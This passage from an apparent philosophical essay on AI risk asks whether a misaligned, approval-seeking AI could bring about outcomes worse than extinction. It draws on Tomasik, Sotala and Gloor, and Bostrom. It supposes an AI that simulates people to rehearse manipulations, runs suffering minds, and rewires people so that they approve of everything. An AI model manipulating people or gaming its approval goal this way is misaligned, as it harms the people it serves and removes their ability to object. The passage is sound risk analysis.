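An outcome with enough suffering could be worse than extinction, which ends people's suffering as well as whatever good they would have enjoyed. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that the danger of severe suffering on an enormous scale is comparable in severity to that of extinction. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* lists uncontrolled, misaligned AI as one of three possible sources of such suffering.

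Goals about people's reactions deserve particular suspicion here because they are close to things people value. Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI that almost shares human values may fill the universe with creatures much like us and get something wrong, whereas an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips does not aim to create minds. In his example, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the creatures live with severe depression or anxiety. In a more extreme case, an error reverses the AI's goal, so that it makes whatever people value least. Mink would come close to this in the version of its story where it prefers angry partners.

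An AI that accepted approval from minds simpler than ours could run many more of them on the same computing power. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so Tomasik roughly calculates that simulating 28 cows might take as much computing as simulating one person. If the simpler minds had bad lives, there would be far more bad lives than if the AI had accepted approval only from humans.

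Suffering could also occur while the AI is working out how to please people. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to conscious minds inside its own computations. For example, an AI might simulate people in detail to learn how they think, then delete the simulations. An AI that wants approval could use such simulations to test thousands of manipulations before choosing one for a real person. If the simulations can feel, making real people content could involve a great deal of suffering that those people never see.

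The main reply is that the stand-ins that take the least computing may feel nothing. An AI whose goal is a smile or the words "good job" doesn't need a mind behind them, and it will leave out feelings if they take extra computing to produce. Tomasik accepts a version of this objection to his own argument. An AI with distorted human values might misunderstand consciousness and create much less of it than an AI that shared our values. It might also have learned enough to avoid the worst agonies, while an AI that wanted paperclips would be willing to torture simulated animals if the results were useful. He says he has no firm opinion about which kind of AI would cause more suffering.

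Under the invented figures from earlier, the resources that support 10,000 free people would run 100 million simulations. If there were a 1 percent chance that the simulations suffered, the expected number of sufferers would be 1 million, a hundred times the number of free people. The same calculation applies to pleasure, so it doesn't by itself show that simulations are worse than extinction. But the claim that they probably feel nothing is weak reassurance until someone knows how probable that is and whether anything they did feel would be pleasant.

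If the simulations feel nothing, a world containing only them is hard to distinguish from extinction. Captives in pain are the most likely of the five groups to be worse off than if everyone had died, because their suffering could last as long as the AI could keep them alive.

### The view that contented people would be no catastrophe

The other three groups may all be happy, and some people would regret little about that. A hedonist can point out that many people alive now are lonely, ill or in pain, and that a world of billions who enjoy every day would be a large improvement. Someone from 1500 would find much of modern life offensive, yet few people now wish values had stayed as they were then. Parents also shape what their children want without asking them first. And if Parfit is right that survival is a matter of degree, the boundary between people today and their altered successors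 matters less than it seems.

These arguments make it hard to defend the claim that every altered future is as bad as extinction. If the choice were between extinction and a world of healthy, affectionate people who were unusually easy to please, most people would probably choose the second. Such people could still have friendships, learn things and make music, which objective list theories of well-being can count as good.

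But an AI that wants approval would keep friendship and music only where they were the most efficient way to get it. The comparison with parents is also weaker than it seems, because parents usually want their children to be able to disagree with them eventually, and the children often do. Since 1500, people have changed their values partly by arguing with one another and noticing what had gone wrong.

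Nobody knows whether hedonism is true. Free people who tried living by it could find that something was missing and go back, but people whom an AI had altered to approve of everything could never find this, because it would be a form of disapproval.
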